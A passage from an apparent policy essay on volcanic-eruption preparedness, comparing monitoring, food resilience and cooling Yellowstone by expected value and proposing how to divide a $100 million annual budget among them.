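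Using the equipment in normal times slows this decay. A grain reserve stays fresh if managers sell the oldest stock each year and replace it. A seaweed farm that sells to ordinary customers keeps its staff and seed stock, so it can expand more easily in an emergency. Facilities with no everyday use, such as emergency hospitals, need protected upkeep funding and regular exercises with published results.

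### Dividing a budget

Governments can compare measures by asking how soon each one protects people, what remains if the work stops and how many hazards it covers. The next table covers these questions for large eruptions and includes a rough dollar value.

The values in the table are based on an assumed loss of $50 trillion from a supereruption every 17,000 years and $3 trillion from a Tambora-sized eruption every 1,000 years. Together these cause an expected loss of about $5.9 billion a year. Monitoring is assumed to reduce that loss by 2%, with the benefit building up evenly over five years, and food resilience by 10%, building up evenly over ten. Cooling is assumed to gradually remove all of Yellowstone's risk, which is taken to be one eruption every 730,000 years. The discount rate is 1%, and costs have not been subtracted.

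| Measure | How soon it protects | What remains if it stops | Hazards covered | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Within about 5 years | Maps and records, but instruments soon fail | Eruptions of all sizes | $12 billion |
| Food resilience | Within about 10 years | Tested designs, but stocks run down | Large eruptions, asteroid impacts, nuclear war, crop failures | $57 billion |
| Cooling Yellowstone | Gradually, over 16,000 years | Most of the cooling, for a long time | One volcano | $43 million |

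Cooling retains the most if work stops, but that does not make up for its slowness and narrow reach. At a discount rate of 1%, food resilience is worth about 1,300 times as much as cooling, even without counting its value against asteroids or nuclear war. At 0.1%, it is still worth nearly 140 times as much. The 2% and 10% figures are guesses, but at the 1% rate, food resilience would have to be less than a thousandth as effective as assumed before cooling was worth more.

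The budget should be split among the measures, because the first dollars spent on any measure usually achieve the most. Suppose each doubling of spending on a measure adds a fixed benefit, proportional to the measure's value in the table. Splitting the budget in proportion to those values then makes the last dollar spent on each measure do equal good. Out of $100 million a year, food resilience would get about $83 million, monitoring $17 million and cooling $62,000. At a discount rate of 0.1%, cooling's share would rise to about $600,000.

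It seems sensible to spend more on monitoring than the formula allocates, perhaps $25 million, because an earlier warning would also give governments time to buy grain and start building farms. Research on cooling could reasonably get up to $1 million for computer models and for instruments in boreholes that others are already drilling, such as those at Krafla in Iceland. That would leave about $74 million for food, with no money yet for wells at Yellowstone.
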